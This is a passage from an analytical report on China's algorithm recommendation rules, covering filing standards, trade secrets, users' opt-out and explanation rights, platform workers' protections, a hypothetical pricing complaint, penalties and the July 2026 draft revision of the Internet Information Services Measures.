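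Someone still has to decide what "rough weights" or "basic logic" means on a form. Wan Wenting and Peng Feirong, in *以标准化实现算法透明研究* (2024), observe that providers alone decide how detailed their published information is, a complaint Liu Tianlong shares. Wan and Peng propose technical standards modelled on Britain's 2021 standard, which came with a template and guidance. They would also extend filing to algorithms used by the Chinese government, from which Cui and Xia expect the most openness.

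A standard would make entries easier to compare and harder to fill with stock phrases, but it would not ensure that they are true. Pi and colleagues found that British bodies publish much fuller records, but that no regulator reviews or verifies them. China reviews filings but publishes little, so copying the British template would be most useful if the CAC also checked the answers. *Governance Reflection on Algorithmic Automated Decision-Making* objects more broadly that governance through transparency and technical standards gives too much weight to instrumental reasoning. That is a fair reason not to treat a completed template as the goal, but it does not help in deciding what the template should contain.

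### The trade-secret objection

Companies' strongest argument against fuller publication is that it would give away valuable secrets. This worry arose as soon as the first list came out. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) noted that the list contained no code, but that it was unclear how much the companies had revealed to the regulator. The regulator apparently does not receive code either.

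Courts have given the objection considerable weight. Cui and Xia cite an American case in which a court refused to let a defendant named Loomis see how sentencing software had scored him, and another in which a judge declined to make Google hand over source code to the media company Viacom. Wan and Peng cite a Shenzhen judgment in a dispute between the companies Zhisou and Guangsu Woniu, which they read as a sign that Chinese law now protects algorithms as trade secrets.

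These cases do not settle what a public filing should contain, because protection against a rival who takes an algorithm is different from a right to withhold a plain description from users. Secrecy also does not always prevail in Chinese courts. Wan and Peng describe a case against Alimama, Alibaba's advertising business, in which the court held that the logic behind a big-data analysis was a fact requiring proof and that a technical report alone was not enough.

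Cui and Xia answer the objection with a principle of proportionality, under which the law should require enough disclosure to inform the public, by the means that harm the secret least. This suits the filing system because much of what it withholds is hardly secret. Anyone can find an app's personalisation controls by opening its settings. The CAC could publish that field, the measures to protect minors and a short statement of the main risks without exposing any code. Training data and exact weights are harder cases. For these, a strict duty of confidentiality on officials, which Xu supports, as do Cui and Xia, makes more sense than publication.

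Another reply is to offer companies something in return for disclosure. Cai Lin, in *智能算法专利保护的制度探索* (2019), favours patents because inventors must make an invention public to patent it. Cui and Xia would encourage patents for algorithms that are easy to explain. But patents are voluntary, and a company that adjusts its recommendations every week may prefer secrecy to a slow application for a version it will soon replace.

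He Huaiwen and Jirimutu go further in *论自动化决策算法的知识产权保护* (2023) and propose a new exclusive right in registered algorithms, which they connect with regulation and publication. Such a right could make companies want to register, rather than see registration as a burden. But it would need a different kind of record, because an exclusive right has to distinguish one company's algorithm from everyone else's, and NetEase's published description would also fit most of its competitors' algorithms.

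## What users can demand and how platforms are held to account

The Provisions have a separate chapter on users' rights, which applies whether or not a provider has to file. A person might want a feed to stop using their shopping history, or want to know why an app charged them more than a friend. The chapter deals with such demands, which a public filing does little to meet.

*Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* (2022), in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) explains the legal principles behind the Provisions, distinguishes general rules from two special duties, filing and self-assessment. The special duties apply only to services that meet the filing threshold, because the CAC associates those services with national security risks. Other rules protect particular groups, such as minors and couriers, and bind any provider that serves them.

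| Duty | Who must comply | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users about the algorithm and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings (Article 16) | Every provider | Set in the Provisions |
| Offer a way out of personalised recommendations, control over profile tags, and an explanation where the algorithm has a major effect on a user (Article 17) | Every provider | Set in the Provisions |
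| Run convenient complaint channels, with a clear procedure and time limits for replies (Article 22) | Every provider | Set in the Provisions |
| Protect minors, older people, workers and consumers (Articles 18 to 21) | Any provider that serves the group | Left to other laws and rules |
| File the algorithm and display the filing number (Articles 24 and 26) | Services that meet the threshold | Set in the Provisions |
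| Carry out a security assessment (Article 27) | Services that meet the threshold | Left to other laws and rules |

The Provisions therefore set their own penalty for a missing complaint channel, but leave an unfair price to other legislation.

### Switching recommendations off

Under Article 17, a provider must either offer an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or, in DigiChina's translation, "a convenient option to switch off" the recommendations. The provider must stop the recommendations as soon as a user switches them off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that the system attaches to them, such as "considerable buying power", which a company might infer from the model of someone's phone. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law already required a similar opt-out from automated marketing and information feeds.

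In early 2022, an IT professional tested the new switches for turning off personalised recommendations and described the results in a commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS. Several large apps had hidden the switches, and the writer took some time to find them. With personalisation off, the main feed on the question-and-answer site Zhihu showed no more than three new items a day, kept repeating old answers and included nothing from the site's own hot list. The writer suspected Zhihu of thinning out the feed to make people switch personalisation back on.

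One person's rough count on one app can't establish a motive, since Zhihu may not have built a decent feed for people who opted out. But the test did find a gap in Article 17, which specifies what the provider must stop but sets no standard for what it offers instead. The writer also suggests requiring users' express permission before personalisation starts, on the model of European data protection law. That would solve hidden switches, but a platform could still give a poor feed to everyone who refused.

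A commentary on algorithmic harm, also from 2022 and translated by CSIS, points out that a tag is not the same thing as personal information, so it is unclear how far the statutory right to delete personal information can support the deletion of tags. The final Provisions also dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased" tags and kept only a ban on tags built from illegal or harmful keywords. The commentary approves of this change because the dropped phrase was vague and hard to apply, but the narrower ban gives users less protection. For example, a tag that marks someone as a careless spender does not break the keyword rule, and that person can delete it only if the app shows it to them.

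### The right to an explanation

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law governs automated decisions that companies make using personal information. The process must be transparent and the result fair, and the company may not set unreasonably different prices or other terms for different people. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Article 17 of the Provisions similarly requires providers of recommendation algorithms to explain such an effect and bear liability for it according to law.

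Neither article defines a major effect. A refused loan would surely count, but an extra 60 yuan for a hotel room might not. The articles also don't specify whether a platform must give the person reasons for the particular decision or only a general account of the system. A platform will prefer the general account, because it can reuse the text it already publishes under Article 16.

Even a willing platform may struggle to give reasons for a single decision. The off-switch commentary notes that engineers who use deep learning often can't say why it works. The ban on unreasonable prices is easier to rely on because it requires neither a major effect nor an explanation of how the model works.

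### Children, older people and platform workers

Providers that serve minors must develop suitable modes for them, and may not push content that encourages them to imitate dangerous behaviour or draws them into addiction. Having such a mode does not ensure that it is suitable. The harm commentary cites a newspaper's research centre, which found advertising links to adult content on the home page of the youth mode in Dragonfly FM, an audio app. Article 19 requires providers to suit their services to older users' needs in travel, medical care and shopping, and to monitor for fraud.

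Article 20 requires platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours, rewards and penalties. The harm commentary predicted that workers would then no longer depend on viral articles for protection. Press reports had, for example, pushed Meituan to replace its single predicted delivery time with a range.

*Caijing* magazine's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes a rider in Henan who reached a shop, found that it was not taking delivery orders and cancelled the job. The platform fined the rider 50 yuan and rejected an appeal, saying the evidence did not show the merchant's details. Article 20 offers this rider little, because it sets no standard for hearing an appeal. In *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制*, Tian Silu (2022) argues for stronger limits on employers, under which workers would know about and understand the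 systems that manage them, and an algorithm would not directly decide matters of major interest to them.

Draft rules that the labour ministry published on 8 October 2026 would partly achieve this. According to *Caijing*, they treat algorithms, appeal channels and the procedure for answering appeals as part of a platform's labour rules, and they put the internet regulator in charge of supervising the algorithms. They also include the principle of 算法取中, under which platforms should base targets on middling results rather than the strictest ones their systems can calculate. The *People's Daily* (2026) reported that the ministry took comments until 8 November.

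Wang Tianyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains whom the draft would protect in *Legal Daily*'s *以人为本助力劳动者走出算法之“困”* (2026). A platform that controls a worker closely enough must sign an employment contract, and one that manages the worker more loosely must sign a written agreement. The rules do not cover people who run their own business through a platform, so platforms would have a reason to describe their riders as independent.

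Beijing has adopted a more precise standard for delivery work. According to the *Beijing News*'s *8月新规* (2026), platforms there have had to calculate delivery times from average speeds within the legal limit since 1 August 2026, and may not recommend routes that go against traffic. Riders can check both requirements with a map and a clock, which they couldn't do with a general duty to improve an algorithm.

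### One price complaint, from platform to court

Suppose a regular customer of a travel app sees a hotel room for 480 yuan while a friend with a new account sees the same room for 420. Article 21 of the Provisions forbids unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits. The customer takes screenshots and complains through the channel that Article 22 requires.

The platform could answer that the friend received a new-user discount, or that the hotel changed its price between the two searches. China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms accept new-user offers as a justification if they last a reasonable time. Those guidelines concern only companies with a dominant market position, but a smaller company would probably make the same argument. The customer can ask for an explanation, though the platform may reply that 60 yuan is not a major effect.

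The customer's next step is to complain to a regulator. Article 30 lets anyone report a breach to the CAC or another responsible department, which must deal with the report promptly. For a complaint about pricing, the market regulator is the obvious choice. Officials can find out much more than the customer can, because Article 28 obliges providers to keep network records and to support inspections with technical help and data. They could ask the provider to run the same search with the customer's purchase history removed. If the price falls to 420 yuan, the provider would need to explain the difference. A penalty, however, would not return the 60 yuan to the customer.

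A customer who wants compensation may have to go to court. The Provisions do not set out a claim for compensation, so the customer would rely on consumer law or the Personal Information Protection Law. Under Article 69 of the latter, a company that has infringed someone's personal information rights and caused a loss must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. The customer still has to show the infringement and the loss.

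The filed documents could help the customer here. The public entry may show that the app uses past purchases, but the self-assessment report may be more useful. If the report listed unfair pricing as a risk and described a safeguard, the customer could ask whether the safeguard was running that day. The customer can't download the report, but can ask the court to obtain it as evidence that a party is unable to collect alone. The company operating the app would probably object that the report contains trade secrets.

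Even with the report, the claim may fail. The app may have filed the algorithm that ranks hotels but not the one that sets prices, since pricing is not among the five types in Article 2. A filing also describes a system in general, while this dispute is about one search on one evening. The app's logs would be much better evidence of which data affected the price. Few people will sue over 60 yuan, so inspections matter more than individual rights for this kind of harm.

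### Fines, orders and judgments

Under Article 31, the regulator first warns or publicly criticizes a provider that breaches its duties on notice, off switches, complaints or filing, and orders it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or if the case is serious, the regulator must suspend the provider's information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Article 33 sets the same range of fines for serious cases of obtaining a filing by deception.

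A fine of 100,000 yuan would matter little to a large platform, although a suspension could hurt it badly. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases, and these take precedence over the fines in Article 31. A hidden off switch could therefore cost a company far more than the fines in the Provisions. According to Iteya, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) in *China Legal Update*, a draft revision of the E-Commerce Law published in July 2026 would also allow fines of up to 5 per cent of turnover for the most serious breaches.

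Regulators have also enforced the duties by instructing platforms directly. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reports that the city's regulator ordered major platforms to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. This is close to the wording of Article 16, which had already been in force for more than three years. The need for an order suggests that platforms had not complied well on their own.

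Several companies had begun to disclose more before the order. Wang Xiaowei (2025), in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, reports that Douyin publicly explained its algorithm for the first time in April 2025 and that Weibo, which regulators had once summoned for talks, began adding short explanations to hot-search terms. Meituan promised to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of that year, which would help late riders more than any description of the algorithm.

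Commentators call the video company iQIYI's copyright suit against ByteDance China's first algorithm recommendation case. iQIYI sued because ByteDance's news app Toutiao had recommended users' clips from the television drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*. It argued that ByteDance knew or should have known about the infringement, according to a commentary translated by CSIS. In *论“算法推荐”视阈下的互联网平台注意义务*, Li Hongjiang and Qiao Yuda date the judgment to 21 December 2021 and treat it as the first step towards a higher duty of care for platforms.

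The judgment came before the Provisions took effect, so it does not apply them. iQIYI also had advantages that the hotel customer lacks, including an exclusive right and publicly viewable clips. But a case about filed documents would also raise the question of what the platform should have known, and if a danger is described in a company's self-assessment report, that is good evidence the company knew about it.

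### Harm, liability and constitutional rights

Chinese writers differ on what platforms should answer for. The commentary on algorithmic harm proposes matching the legal response to the type and severity of the harm. It groups harms into labelling, manipulation and discrimination, and combines targeted regulation with rights for users and liability for platforms. This suits the hotel case, where a right to delete tags does little for a customer who can't see that a price is personalised. The commentary also presents filing as part of this graded approach, but filing fits it poorly, because the filing threshold covers a small forum and could miss a pricing algorithm that overcharges millions of people.

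Xia Jianghao's *新就业形态中人工智能的法律规制* (2025), on AI in platform work, puts more weight on liability. Xia wants the law to settle who is liable for the harm AI causes and on what standard of fault. Otherwise, a rider injured while following an impossible schedule may find the platform and its local delivery contractor blaming each other.

Qin Qianhong and Wang Yuting (2024), in *数字时代的“表达”*, argue that recommendation algorithms quietly interfere with the information on which people's freedom of expression depends. In their view, contracts protect users poorly because users have little real choice about the terms, and because consent is an odd basis for giving up rights that belong to public law. Legislation exists, but it is hard to enforce. They would therefore let constitutional rights influence relations between users and platforms, and use the constitution to divide responsibility between platforms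 and government. They also want recommendation rules to undergo constitutional review.

Their argument covers harm that consumer law misses, such as a feed that buries lawful opinions without costing anyone money. The argument would be hard to use in a lawsuit, because Chinese civil courts do not cite the constitution as the basis for a judgment. The state also contributes to the problem they describe, since Article 11 of the Provisions requires platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in hot searches. A serious constitutional limit would therefore have to apply to official instructions as well as to companies' choices.

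### The July 2026 draft

On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, the 2000 administrative regulation on which the Provisions are partly based. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the revision would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and take in duties from many separate rules, including those on recommendation algorithms. Comments closed on 2 August. Iteya and colleagues still listed the revision as a draft on 27 August, and the State Council does not appear to have adopted it since.

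The draft has a new section on "intelligent information services", meaning online services that use AI. According to the financial news service Yicai (2026), it would forbid providers from forcing users to use such services and strengthen protection for workers whose jobs are directly connected with platform services. The ban could go further than Article 17 if regulators read it broadly. It would be much more useful if it covered platforms that don't strictly force anyone but make opting out unattractive, for example by leaving people who opt out with three new items a day.

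Neither Yicai's summary of the changes nor CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) mentions algorithm filing. CCTV reports that services meeting the familiar threshold would have to carry out security assessments, and that every internet information service would need approval from the telecommunications regulator. Iteya and colleagues instead read the draft as keeping the existing system of licences and filings for websites. On either reading, approval to run a website is separate from filing an algorithm.

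The Measures' higher rank would matter most to someone in a dispute. A civil court can cite an administrative regulation directly as a ground for its judgment, but can use a departmental rule only to support its reasoning. A contract term that violates a mandatory provision of an administrative regulation can be void, so a platform could find it harder to rely on terms of service that make users accept an AI feature. If the final text expressly required large models to be tested, it could also provide the legal basis that large-model filing now lacks.

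Wang Limei, of China University of Political Science and Law, was one of two scholars who commented on the draft for CCTV. Wang argues that platforms shape what people see because they control the architecture and the algorithms, so they should build social responsibility into their products. Wang expects modes for minors and services for older people to shift companies from maximising traffic towards maximising users' welfare. But the Provisions have required such modes and services since 2022, so whether this happens depends more on better enforcement than on new wording.

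Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, welcomes the draft's blacklist of seriously dishonest companies, because offenders now escape penalties by setting up again under another name. Zhi also wants mainstream values to guide algorithmic recommendations, and hopes the rules will curb vulgar content, faked traffic and manufactured trends. These concerns are mainly about public order online. A customer who paid 60 yuan too much would benefit more if the app had to record why it showed that price.
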